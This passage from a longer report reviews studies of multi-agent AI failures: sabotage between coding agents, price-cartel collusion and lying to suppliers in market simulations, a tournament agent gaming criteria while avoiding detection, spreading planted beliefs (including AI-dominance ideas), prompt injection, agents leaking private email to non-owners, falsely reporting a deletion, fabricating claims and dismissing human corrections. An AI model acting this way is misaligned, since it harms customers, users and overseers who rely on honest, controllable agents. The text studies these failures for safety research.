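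Finally, mistakes in these experiments had few real consequences. Nobody was relying on the fantasy game, and no real professor missed a meeting. In a company, people would probably notice a double booking and step in, so the group of agents might recover from failures that ended an experimental run. People would be less likely to notice that an agent hadn't shared a fact only it had, so the company could hire the wrong candidate without learning that one of its agents had information pointing to a better one.

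## Experiments on conflict, collusion and the spread of behaviour between agents

Agents with a shared goal mostly fail by wasting effort or losing information. Agents with conflicting goals can do more damage, because one may be able to succeed only by stopping another. Agents that cooperate too readily can also harm people outside the group.

How these experiments should be interpreted depends on where the bad behaviour came from. Agents may come up with it unprompted, the set-up may reward it, or the researchers may plant it to imitate an attacker. An experiment with planted behaviour can show what an attacker could achieve, but it provides little evidence of how often agents would misbehave on their own.

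### Three agents, one program, three languages

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment based on a conflict it had seen between agents in real use. Three instances of one Claude model each had to port the same Python program to a different language, such as Rust or TypeScript. Each agent worked on its own virtual machine, and the program was on a fourth machine that all three could change. At the start, none knew about the others. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model.

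Whichever model they ran, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other. They disabled one another's accounts, disguised their own code as a rival's, and ran scripts that kept shutting down rival programs, and some of the hostile code copied itself.

Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds: one agent won by force, usually by locking the others out; all but one gave up; all three agreed on a truce; or the conflict was still going on after four hours. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, most ended by force or were still going on after four hours. In many of the truces, the agents realised that they had received conflicting instructions, removed their hostile code, apologised in files or in notes attached to code changes, and asked for a human to decide.

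The 98% measures only how the episodes ended, so it doesn't show that conduct improves with capability. The Mythos models often locked the other agents out before agreeing to a truce. An agent that is better at managing servers is also faster at taking one over, so skill alone doesn't make it more considerate. Anthropic suspects it matters more that an agent considers what the others are trying to do, which Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to do, and that it stops to ask a person when its instructions no longer make sense. Developers have instead been working towards agents that get past obstacles without help.

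A truce can also leave the users worse off. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents held a tournament to see which language made the program run best. The Rust agent looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be caught "metric shopping". The losing agents then gave up the tasks their users had assigned, which ended the fight, although no human had agreed to let a tournament decide.

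Nobody told the agents to sabotage each other, but the set-up made conflict unavoidable and gave them enough control over the shared machine to win by force. Anthropic doesn't report what happens when agents have fewer permissions or know from the start that colleagues are working on the same program. Either change might prevent much of the fighting. Anderson worries that more aggressive training could make agents so eager to finish their tasks that even a small mismatch between instructions leads to conflict.

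### Sellers who match prices

Agents can also cause harm by cooperating. In another experiment, Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product. Each paid a wholesale price of 10 and had to maximise its own profit. Economists call this a Bertrand game. If customers always buy from the cheapest seller, a seller can take the whole market by charging slightly less than the others, so competition in a single round should push the price down almost to 10.

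When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once. One argued in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. But agents that could not communicate directly also matched each other's prices to the penny, using a public board that listed what everyone charged.

The sellers didn't need to talk because the game was repeated and they could see each other's prices. Suppose three sellers charge 14 and share 30 customers. Each earns 40 per round. A seller that drops its price to 13.99 gets all 30 customers and earns about 120, but the others see this on the board. If they respond by selling at cost from then on, the first seller has gained about 80 once and lost 40 in every later round. With $n$ sellers and a chance $\delta$ that the game continues after each round, matching pays at least as well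 as undercutting when

$$\frac{1}{n} \cdot \frac{1}{1-\delta} \geq 1, \quad \text{or} \quad \delta \geq 1 - \frac{1}{n}$$

The chance of another round has to be at least 67% for three sellers and at least 87.5% for eight. The numbers in this example are invented, apart from the wholesale price. A seller can use the board to propose a higher price by charging it, and to punish a rival by undercutting that rival. Some of the matching may also have happened without any strategy, since copies of one model often make identical choices.

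The agents clearly colluded when they had the private channel. They were serving their own sellers, who wanted profit, but they made an agreement at customers' expense in a market where they were supposed to compete. Whether they also colluded without the channel depends on how high their prices were, which Anthropic doesn't say, though it calls the behaviour collusion. Matching prices alone don't prove collusion, because sellers in fierce competition would also all charge the same amount, just above 10. If prices stayed well above 10, customers lost as much as they would have under an agreement, and economists would call it tacit collusion. Competition law generally treats the two cases differently, because it forbids agreements but usually allows a seller to watch its rivals and follow their prices.

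An agent's written reasoning might help settle what it intended. Soltes, a researcher who studies such agents, told the Harvard Gazette (2026) that the logs can sometimes resemble evidence of *mens rea*, the "guilty mind" that criminal law looks for. He found it much harder to say whether the company that used the agent, the developer of the model or the manager who chose it should be responsible.

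Nobody suggested a cartel to Anthropic's seller agents, but the set-up encouraged one because the researchers told the agents to maximise profit and, in some runs, gave them a private place to talk.

### A year of competing vending machines

In Vending-Bench Arena, agents face a similar temptation over a much longer run. Andon Labs, the San Francisco company behind it, puts all the agents' vending machines at one location. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that the agents can send each other emails, goods and money. They know that their rivals are AI systems, but not which model runs each machine, because the agents use human pseudonyms.

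In tests from February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 recruited all three of its rivals into a price cartel, according to the fan site Claude World. It also got a 40% discount by falsely telling a supplier that it bought from nobody else. Futurism reports that the cartel raised the price of bottled water to $3, and that Opus 4.6 steered its rivals towards expensive suppliers and denied doing so months later in the simulation.

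Anderson writes that Anthropic attributed this conduct to two kinds of training, one specific to business and the other meant to make Claude resistant to hostile agents. The second kind could go wrong if an agent that practises against cheating suppliers learns to distrust what they tell it but also comes to treat lying as a normal way to do business.

Anthropic left this training out of Claude Opus 4.8. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports no deception or power-seeking by the new model, which still took part in price cartels, though less than earlier models did. Anderson's claim that the bad behaviours disappeared is therefore slightly too strong. Removing the training apparently made the model more honest but also easier to cheat, and it fell for scam suppliers. It also did much worse at the business and lost to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in the Arena.

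The improvement didn't last. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, from June 2026, reports that Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a competing offer and planned to make a rival dependent on its supplies so it could dictate the rival's prices. Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion in an Arena match against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations.

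Claude Opus 5 followed in July. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, it invented competitors' quotes and broke 11 price truces, while OpenAI's GPT model broke two and Kimi broke one. It identified price fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later moved towards a similar arrangement. TechFeed notes that Anthropic had just announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Both findings can be true, because a model's behaviour in a developer's usual tests need not predict its behaviour in a market with rivals.

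The agent that broke the most truces didn't win the match. TechFeed gives final balances of about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) credits Opus 5 with $11,182, but that appears to be its average from the version without rivals. GPT-5.6 Sol didn't always deal fairly either, since it proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

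These tests give some support to Anthropic's explanation, but Opus 4.8 provides only one before-and-after comparison, and Anthropic surely changed other things between versions. The lies returned in Fable 5 and Opus 5, and none of these accounts establishes whether Anthropic had restored the training for those models. If it had, the return of the lies is further evidence that the training causes them; otherwise, they must have another cause as well.

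The set-up also pushed the agents towards ruthlessness. They competed only on money, and according to *Andon Labs*, a profile of the company, the system prompt for Claude Mythos Preview threatened underperforming agents with shutdown. A model may also treat a simulated market as a game in which bluffing is fair, as it is in poker. Still, the models came up with the specific lies and cartels themselves, and other models under the same pressure broke fewer agreements.

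### Ideas that spread through messages

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from each other's messages. Researchers first studied this as a security problem. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something that an agent will read, such as an email or a web page. Anderson traces research on how injections spread back to at least Lee and Tiwari (2024), who studied injections that also tell the agent to copy them into its own messages. An attacker who reaches one agent this way may eventually reach many.

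*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ideas can spread when agents persuade one another in ordinary conversation. The researchers planted the ideas by having a language model write instructions that gave an agent a belief and told it to spread that belief. They then kept and varied the versions that spread best. They used Kimi K2.5 to write the instructions because Claude models refused.

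In one set-up, six agents worked on a shared coding project. One of them had a planted belief and could only send messages. After 30 turns, the researchers read the other agents' memory files and counted an agent as converted only if its file clearly advocated the belief. Harmless beliefs, such as a concern for whales, generally spread better than harmful ones. In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5 agents started writing code to translate whale calls. The belief that AI systems should dominate humans spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4.

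Gemini agents that adopted the belief wrote code to preserve it and discussed "purging" agents that had not joined. They rarely did anything more harmful. The most serious action, an attempt to change the settings of the cloud machine they ran on, occurred in 1 of 20 trials. When the first agent could write to only one other agent, the belief seldom reached the rest of the group.

Papadopoulos and colleagues tested whether an idea could survive a long chain of agents. Agents met in pairs, exchanged messages and then lost their context, so an idea could continue only if the receiving agent had saved it in a file. Some of the planted messages also asked for an action, from creating a file with an advertisement to deleting a user's files. The most successful messages kept spreading at a fairly steady rate from one meeting to the next.

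How often an agent spread the message depended heavily on where the agent saved it. In 88% of cases, newly converted agents put it in a file that the harness adds to the system prompt in every session. These agents converted the next one in 55% of meetings. Agents that saved the message elsewhere converted the next one in only 17%, mostly because they never brought it up again. At 55%, two meetings per agent are enough to raise the reproduction number above 1. A harness that stops agents from editing the files added to their system prompt would remove the most effective route for spreading the message.

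Ideas also changed as agents retold them. A call for AI rights became a vague promise to take other minds seriously, and a message about American dominance became a note about the agents' dependence on Linux and a common type of processor. The weakened messages often spread as well as the originals. Messages that demanded word-for-word copying changed less.

Papadopoulos and colleagues easily stopped the spread by adding a paragraph to the agents' standing instructions that warned of "patterns of thought that attempt to spread themselves". No warned agent adopted the messages that asked for an action, even when the researchers tried to evolve versions that would get past the warning. Some warned agents persuaded the sender to delete the message. Giving agents a task also reduced the spread, mainly by distracting agents that had adopted a message from passing it on. Agents were more suspicious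 when told that the conversation was taking place on a social network.

Susceptibility to these messages also varied by model, but a model's capability did not predict it well. Sonnet 4.6 was immune, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Haiku 4.5. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but currently limited.

That conclusion seems right for the messages they tested. They tuned most of these messages for Gemini 3 Flash and Haiku 4.5, so an attacker targeting another model might do better. Anderson suggests that the mild result may partly reflect how hard it is to simulate ideas that arise and spread in real groups. The planted messages were often full of talk about consciousness, nodes and resonance, which makes them easy to recognise. An agent that has learned to distrust strange manifestos may still accept a plausible tip from another agent for getting past a test.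 Such tips are closer to what agents shared on the July 2026 message board.

### Influence that the text does not show

A warning helps only if an agent can recognise the influence. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) studied a kind of influence that an agent probably could not recognise. Language models contain accidental associations between unrelated things. In Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, telling the model to love the number 613 makes it more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal. The researchers found such links by trying all 1,000 three-digit numbers.

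The researchers then arranged six agents in a chain and told the first to love a number and spread this love. Each agent wrote to the next, and afterwards the researchers asked every agent for its favourite animal. They discarded the runs in which an agent had mentioned the target animal, which were less than 1% of all runs.

With the most effective number, the first agent named the lion 1,386 times as often as a model with no prior conversation, and the sixth agent 9.4 times as often. These figures exaggerate the effect, because conversations about random numbers also made agents name the lion more often. Compared with random numbers, the most effective number raised the rate by a factor of 66 for the first agent and 6 for the sixth. The average factor for ten selected numbers was 20 for the first agent and 2 for the sixth. The effect on the sixth agent was statistically significant for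 only three of the ten target animals.

The choice of number had very little effect on truthfulness. Weckbecker and colleagues chose numbers that made the first of three agents either more or less accurate on questions about common misconceptions. The third agent then answered 74.2% correctly on average with the "truthful" numbers and 73.8% with the "deceitful" ones. The model scored 78.7% without any such conversation, so talking about numbers lowered its accuracy by about ten times the difference between the two sets. The original subtitle of *Thought Virus* included the phrase "viral misalignment", but the conference version uses the more modest "spreading subliminal biases".

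Papadopoulos and colleagues found an influence that can be strong but is easy to see. The hidden bias that Weckbecker and colleagues found was weak and faded along the chain, so it doesn't look able to sustain itself as the copied messages did. But a defence against one may not work against the other. A filter that looks for lions or lies would miss the hidden bias because the messages contain neither, and an agent warned about contagious ideas might see no harm in another agent's favourite number.

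A monitor could still notice that agents kept praising the same number for no reason. The associations also depend on the model, so a group that mixes models should be harder to influence this way. Researchers have yet to show an influence that is both hidden and strong. In both studies, they planted the influence in the first agent's system prompt, which gave them more access than most attackers would have.

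### Agreement without an attacker

Agents also influence each other when nobody has planted anything. In an experiment described by PsyPost, researchers showed each agent the other agents' opinions and asked it to choose its own. The opinions were random letters, and nobody told the agents to conform. Groups running GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus reached complete agreement, while groups running the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo never did.

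Some models could reach agreement in larger groups than others. ScienceAlert, reporting on research by De Marzo and colleagues, gives estimated limits of about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B and 80 for GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents still reached agreement in a group of 1,000, the largest tested. These models are old. Conforming did no harm here because it didn't matter which random letter the agents chose, but the same tendency would be dangerous if the majority were doing something wrong.

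Group size can also change what agents agree on. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found that interaction can strengthen a model's bias, create a new one or reverse the preference each agent has alone. According to Quadir, of City St George's, University of London, two groups running the same model on the same task can reach opposite outcomes only because one is larger. A developer who tests ten agents therefore can't assume a hundred will behave the same way.

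A group may also settle on an option that is bad for everyone. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) cites a proof by Ellison (1993) that an inferior strategy can take over a network quickly when players interact only with their neighbours and the strategy is the safer choice for a player who is unsure what the others will do. Language models may not follow the rules that the proof assumes for its players.

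### Organisations that act worse than one agent

A group of agents can behave badly even if no agent persuades another of anything. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same 12 tasks to single agents and to organisations of agents with different roles, all running the same model. In ten tasks, a consultancy advised a client on problems that had got real companies into trouble with American regulators. In the other two, a software team built a news recommender and a system for deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. In every task, profit, savings or popularity conflicted with somebody's welfare.

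One client was a bank that wanted to earn more from consumer loans. A single Claude Opus 4.1 agent refused to target the most profitable customers, because this would be predatory lending, and proposed financial health programmes instead. The multi-agent organisation proposed finding customers in poor areas, offering them 18-month loans with automatic refinancing, and minimising scrutiny from regulators. For the consultancy tasks, the ethics score measures how well a proposal fits the principles Anthropic publishes for Claude. Shen and colleagues report that, on scales from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the organisation scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

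Refusals explain some of this difference. If one agent refuses, there is no proposal, but an organisation can carry on without the agents that object. For illustration, suppose each of ten agents independently refuses nine times out of ten. The chance that at least one is willing is still

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$$

But when Shen and colleagues left out all refusals, about 78% of the ethics gap remained. Human raters, who did not know which proposals came from organisations, also rated those proposals as less ethical, giving them an average of 0.38, compared with 0.72 for the single agents' proposals. The gap was larger in the scores from the language model that graded the proposals, 0.42 against 0.85, so the automatic scores probably overstate the difference.

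The transcripts suggest how the organisations went wrong. A manager divided the work, and each agent thought only about its own part. An agent calculating the profits from a loan, for example, had no reason to ask who would be paying. Some agents with broader roles raised objections by email, but other agents ignored them and stopped writing to them. Reviewers in the software team tended to run the existing tests and approve the work. One reviewer approved a colleague's plan that maximised misinformation, even though its own method for recommending news was balanced. The group's result could get worse without any of these agents becoming less ethical, and additional review didn't close the gap.

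A newer model often did. The table shows how much lower organisations scored on ethics than single agents:

| Task | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.48 lower | 0.05 lower |
| News recommendations | 0.14 lower | 0.14 lower |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 lower | 0.01 lower |

On news recommendations, single agents and organisations became more ethical by the same amount with Opus 4.5, so the gap between them did not change. Claude Sonnet 4 had gaps similar to those of Opus 4.1. OpenAI's models showed no general gap, but they are hard to compare because GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even as a single agent and GPT-5-mini had trouble sending emails in the right format. Across 90 versions of the consultancy, the shape of the organisation made little difference, and the share of agents told to ignore ethics mattered more.

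In the main comparison, no agent had such instructions. The tasks did offer a reward for acting badly, but single agents were offered the same reward and acted badly less often. The study is therefore better evidence about the effect of working in a group than the pricing game or the Arena, which have no comparable single agent. It covers models that are now several generations old, and the results for Opus 4.5 suggest that the effect may be smaller in current models, though perhaps not on every task.

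## Field studies of agents left running among people and other agents

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the task, decided who could talk to the agents and ended the run on schedule. In a field study, they leave agents running with real computers and email accounts and record what happens. An agent keeps the same name, accounts and memory for weeks, so people and other agents can respond to it based on its past behavior. Strangers write to it for their own reasons, and situations arise that researchers would not have thought to include in an experiment.

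Causes are hard to establish in field studies. The studies rarely include a comparison group without memory or without a shared chat, and researchers cannot rerun the same week to see whether the same things would happen. Researchers also tend to report striking incidents without counting the uneventful hours around them, so a field study can prove that a failure is possible but seldom shows how common it is.

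### Six agents and twenty testers

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes six agents that twenty AI researchers tried to break over two weeks in February 2026. The agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to tools, messaging services and persistent memory. Each had an email account, access to the chat service Discord, and its own virtual machine with 20 gigabytes of storage. Doug and Mira ran Claude Opus 4.6, while Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn ran Kimi K2.5.

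OpenClaw keeps an agent's personality and standing instructions in text files, loads them into the context at every turn and lets the agent edit them. By default it also wakes the agent every 30 minutes to check for work. Shapira and colleagues gave the agents unrestricted use of the command line and let people other than their owners message them, although OpenClaw advises against giving untrusted people such access. The results therefore describe a loosely secured system, as the researchers acknowledge.

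The agents were also less independent than this set-up suggests. People started most of the agents' actions, and the agents kept asking for instructions even when told to act on their own. Bugs in OpenClaw's scheduler explain some of this, but the agents still rarely scheduled their own work after an upgrade fixed the bugs.

Each agent had an owner but also obeyed other people. A researcher who owned neither Doug nor Mira simply asked them to list, create and transfer files, and they did most of it without asking why. Getting access to private email took more effort. One tester blamed Ash for a privacy breach, claimed that time was running out and asked for a table of all recent messages. Ash returned 124 records and then, on request, the full text of nine emails that had nothing to do with the tester. Jarvis refused to reveal a social security number when a tester asked for it directly,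 but then sent the whole email that contained it.

An agent's files name its owner, but the model has no reliable way to check who is writing. A tester changed his Discord name to that of Ash's owner. This failed at first because Ash detected that the account number was different. It worked in a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier attempt, and Ash deleted its memory and instruction files at the tester's request.

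Ash also reported success at a task it had not completed. A tester emailed it a secret and later asked it to delete the email, which it had no tool to do. The tester kept pressing, so Ash suggested resetting the email account, and the tester approved. Ash wiped the mail software on its own machine and announced that the secret was gone. Nobody had asked for this false report. The email was still in the mailbox on the provider's server, and the owner had to reinstall the software.

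The incident had an unplanned continuation the next day, when the owner asked Ash to post a summary of what it had done. Ash published its version on Moltbook, a social network for agents, and an agent from outside the laboratory put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing credentials. In fact, the tester had given Ash the secret, a made-up password, and asked Ash to delete it.

Wasteful exchanges were harder to judge. Ash and Flux once seemed stuck in an endless conversation, and their owner panicked and shut Flux down, but a person had actually been prompting the agents every few messages. Shapira and colleagues then tried to create a real loop. A tester told the two agents to answer every message from the other with a thought and a question. The agents continued for about an hour, designed a coordination protocol nobody had requested, and then switched off the scheduled jobs that kept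 the exchange going.

Unfinished background work may be the more practical problem. When a tester asked Ash to keep checking a file, it started two programs with no stopping condition and declared the set-up complete. Another agent, instructed to check its inbox and reply when appropriate, repeatedly answered the same emails because it had not been told to skip those it had already answered. No hostile tester was involved in that failure, and a human assistant would have understood the instruction.

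Agents also corrected each other. The same tester asked Doug and Mira separately to move a file, and Doug refused while Mira complied. When their owner reminded them to check their email, both posted summaries of their work in a shared channel. Doug recognised the tester's approach and, without being prompted, warned Mira, which said it would refuse such requests in future. The researchers found no record of this policy in Mira's memory files, so it may not have lasted beyond that conversation.

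Agreement between agents could also give false reassurance. In another test, a researcher emailed Doug and Mira, claimed to be their owner and said that an impostor had taken over his Discord account. Both agents rightly rejected the story, but they checked it by asking the account's user whether he was really their owner, and an impostor would also have said yes. Each agent then treated the other's agreement as a second check, although both had relied on the same account.

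Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate failure rates or document every unsuccessful attack. In one case, a tester persuaded the agent Ash to follow a "constitution", an online document that the tester could secretly edit. Ash refused to act on the planted instructions about half the time, so the tester reworded them until it complied. The case shows that a patient attacker can succeed, but an ordinary user would not have kept trying. Ash also sent the document's link to another agent unprompted, which could have extended the tester's influence to that agent.

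### Agents with a shared chat and long memories

In AI Village, failures arose without anybody trying to provoke them. AI Digest, a group that explains AI capabilities to the public, has run the project since April 2025. Agents from competing developers each have a computer, internet access and a Google account, and they talk in a shared group chat. Tekofsky reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that 19 models worked on 16 goals that year, each lasting one to four weeks. The project began with four agents running two hours a day. Kozobarich, who followed the project as an outside observer, reports in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that 27 agents were running eight hours a day in 2026.

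With help from people in the chat, the agents raised about $2,000 for charity and brought 23 people to an event in a San Francisco park. After AI Digest closed the chat to people, the agents sold $200 of merchandise and recruited 39 participants for an experiment that had no control condition.

The shared chat helped with some goals and hurt with others. In a contest to do well at as many video games as possible, agents announced which games they were beating, and others switched to those games and scored higher than they would have alone. When AI Digest repeated the contest without shared messages, the agents stayed with the first game they tried. But when AI Digest gave a single agent one of the group's goals, it was typically about as effective as the whole group. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that groups made almost no difference on average, although AI Digest ran only a few such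 trials.

While the agents were planning the park event, the one running OpenAI's o3 described a nonexistent contact list of 93 people. The other agents quickly accepted this without checking, and the group lost more than eight hours to it. In Anthropic's hiring discussions, groups often failed to use true facts that only one agent knew. Here the agents did use what one agent told them, but sharing information didn't help because none of them checked it.

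Memory made other false beliefs last. After 40 actions, an agent in the Village decides what to add to its memory file, and it summarises the file when it gets too long. Kozobarich found that the summaries often kept conclusions but dropped the doubts attached to them, so a guess could become an established fact. Agents in the compaction experiments lost rules in the same way.

The worst example began when the agents built a website that checked whether people qualified for benefits, and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite, probably automated rejection. The agents took the reply as evidence that the website was useful and recorded in memory that all future messages should mention it. By the end of the campaign, they were telling people that Heifer's staff used the website to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries.

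Across this goal and one about promoting a game, Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, most of them with invented claims. Only dozens arrived, because the rest went to addresses that didn't exist. To find out how often agents fabricated things on purpose, AI Digest reviewed 109,000 summaries of their reasoning. It found 64 cases of an agent saying it would make something up and then doing so, or about one for every 1,700 summaries. This is one of the few rates reported in these field studies, but it misses any fabrication that the agent didn't mention in its reasoning. Tekofsky reports that many false claims showed no sign of intent.

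People could not always correct the agents. The agents once spent a day looking for a document they had imagined, and when people told them it did not exist, they treated the correction as gaslighting. They took the long search recorded in their logs as evidence that the document existed. One agent later wrote a history of the Village that praised the group for trusting its shared experience over the people in charge.

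The agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro developed its false beliefs over a much longer period. In 2025 it kept misclicking, recorded the results in memory as software errors, and came to expect more of them. It published a plea for help as a "trapped AI". AI Village's *Saving Gemini* describes a manifesto the agent wrote in 2026 about an intelligent adversary it believed was sabotaging its computer. By then it had run for more than 1,400 hours.

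Other agents helped to correct this belief. AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026) reports that in June the project made this the whole group's goal. The agents got Gemini to run basic network tests, which contradicted its theory, and it withdrew the claim that afternoon. The correction came through the shared chat, although Gemini's earlier complaints had led other agents to doubt their own computers. The Village runs only one copy of each model, so it is unclear whether Gemini 2.5 Pro is prone to such beliefs or whether bad luck in this copy's history led to this one. Starting a second copy with an empty memory would help to settle that.

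The same problem complicates comparisons between older and newer models. Tekofsky reports that o3 often abandoned its goals to work on spreadsheets, while GPT-5.2 had not done so. In a chess tournament, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 15 matches and Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 8. Newer models are very probably better at this work, but they also joined with little or no accumulated memory, and GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, had only had weeks to develop similar problems.

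Newer models also have different problems. In August 2026, the AI Village team reported that GPT-5.6 agents restricted their own messages more than their prompts required. One had filled its memory with rules against contacting anybody, even though its goal was outreach to other agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to support a fictional performance measure that another agent was promoting, while older models had usually gone along with the group. The team chose these examples after the July 2026 OpenAI case because they resembled or contrasted with it, and acknowledges that it had the benefit of hindsight.

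### Moltbook and the people behind its agents

Moltbook, where Ash had posted its account, is a discussion site modelled on Reddit that officially admits only agents. It opened in late January 2026, and within days its agents seemed to be debating their own consciousness, founding a religion about crustaceans and declaring humanity obsolete. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reports the site's own totals of more than 2.8 million agents and 12 million comments. Many of the agents also worked as personal assistants or programmers for their owners.

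The description of Moltbook in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) as a society with no human users in the interaction is hard to defend. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, reviews investigations by the security company Wiz and the news site 404 Media. Wiz found only about 17,000 human accounts behind a claimed 1.5 million agents, and 404 Media found that an exposed database let people post as any agent. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute traced several famous screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that never appeared on the site.

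Human influence comes in degrees. An owner may write a post personally, tell an agent to post about a topic, or give it a personality weeks earlier and leave it alone. Li tried to separate agents that acted on their own from those that people prompted by looking at when they posted. OpenClaw agents typically woke to check Moltbook every four hours or more, so Li expected independent agents to post at regular intervals. He measured regularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by their mean $\mu$:

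$$\text{CoV} = \frac{\sigma}{\mu}$$

Li treated agents with a value below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as influenced by people. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were in the autonomous group, 54.8% were in the human-influenced group, and the rest were in between.

These shares are rough, because an independent agent can easily look irregular. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours and publishes three posts in quick succession each time. The gaps are roughly 0, 0 and 4 hours, which gives a coefficient of about 1.4, so Li's method would class this perfectly regular agent as human-influenced. Such bursts are plausible, since *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) found that 14,122 of 34,905 authors exceeded a rate of ten posts an hour. The method could also class a human-directed agent as independent, for example if its owner told it to advertise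 a cryptocurrency at fixed intervals.

As a check, Li looked at a 44-hour shutdown of the site, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. The overall share was 54.8% among agents with enough posts to classify, which would make the contrast smaller. The result is consistent with owners of irregular agents paying closer attention, but it doesn't establish who decided what those agents posted.

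Li also traced six viral themes to the agents that started them, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. If only 15.3% of agents count as autonomous and each theme had started with a random agent, the chance that none of the six came from an autonomous one would be

$$(1 - 0.153)^6 \approx 0.37$$

The security findings and the faked screenshots are better reasons to doubt the dramatic stories. Brach and colleagues also cite research that found that activity peaked during North American and European business hours, which suggests that people often triggered the posts. Together, this evidence makes it unsafe to assume that agents produced the religion or the manifestos spontaneously.

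Language models probably did write most of the text, given how fast it appeared. In the first 12 days, the median post received its first comment after 34 seconds. Most of this activity was shallow. Li found that 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post instead of to another comment, and that agents returned each other's comments far less often than people do in human networks. Four accounts that coordinated their timing to within a second produced 32% of all comments, until the site intervened. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) raises the possibility that the site was largely a thin imitation of human exchange.

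Exchanges this short leave little chance for one agent to persuade another and for the second to pass the idea on. Still, *MoltNet* (2026), a study of 148,000 agents, found some influence. Agents posted more after receiving many upvotes, and their posts then moved further from the personality they had declared. This looks like goal drift, but owners may also have noticed what was popular and asked for more of it. Hostile comments early in a thread made later replies more hostile, though agents usually stopped responding before a quarrel escalated, without needing people to calm things down.

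The site's security problems were more serious than its manifestos. Brach and colleagues found passwords, access keys for online services and recovery phrases for cryptocurrency wallets in public posts. Li cites an analysis that detected prompt injections in 2.6% of the content. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites another that found language urging some action in 18.4% of posts, though such language need not be hostile. These percentages measure what agents could read. Measuring how often agents obeyed would require records from their owners' machines.

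Brach and colleagues also tested whether training on Moltbook's posts could harm future models. After they trained a version of Qwen2.5 on the posts, its score on a test of truthfulness fell from 36.6% to 18.7%. Training the same model on an equal number of human posts from Reddit, with the same settings, lowered the score almost as much, to 21.4%. This suggests that most of the drop was not specific to the agents' writing.

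### Duration, communication or permissions

The three studies differ in all the conditions that might explain their failures:

| | Duration | Who could influence the agents | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agents of Chaos* | Two weeks, with many incidents lasting one conversation | Twenty researchers and other agents | Unrestricted command line and editable instructions |
| AI Village | More than a year, with memory carried between goals | Mainly other agents after the chat closed to people | A computer, internet access and email |
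| Moltbook | Days or weeks in the main studies | Owners, other agents and anyone who exploited the site's weak security | Set by each owner, with few limits on posting |

One way to compare the causes of these failures is to ask which single change would have prevented each one. In *Agents of Chaos*, loose permissions best explain the most harmful cases. Ash could not have wiped its mail software without control of the machine, and it could not have handed over 124 email records if the harness had let only the owner request them. Running the agents for one day instead of two weeks would have prevented neither. These attacks required agents to communicate with people, but not with one another.

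Moltbook's clearest failures also involved permissions. Its operators left the database exposed and did not limit how many agents one person could register, and owners let agents that held their passwords post freely. Agents communicated at an enormous scale, but the public posts provide little evidence that long conversations between them caused the leaks or the viral stories.

AI Village doesn't fit this pattern. Tighter permissions would have kept the false emails away from charities, but the agents would still have believed their own claims. Communication was the main problem with the imaginary contact list, which wasted so much time because every agent heard about it. Gemini's belief in an adversary was probably due mainly to how long the agent ran, since it kept reading its own record of past errors. The Heifer story depended on both duration and communication, because memory preserved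 an exaggeration and several agents repeated it.

The studies' findings also partly reflect their set-ups. Researchers who spend two weeks looking for security holes will mostly find missing permissions, while observers who follow the same agents for a year have time to see false memories grow. None of the studies varied duration, communication and permissions separately. AI Digest could do so fairly easily by clearing some agents' memories each week and removing others from the chat. It has more data than its team can process and now offers grants of $1,000 to $6,000 to people who want to analyse it. Their work may produce some of the missing base rates.

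## What developers report from using long-running agents

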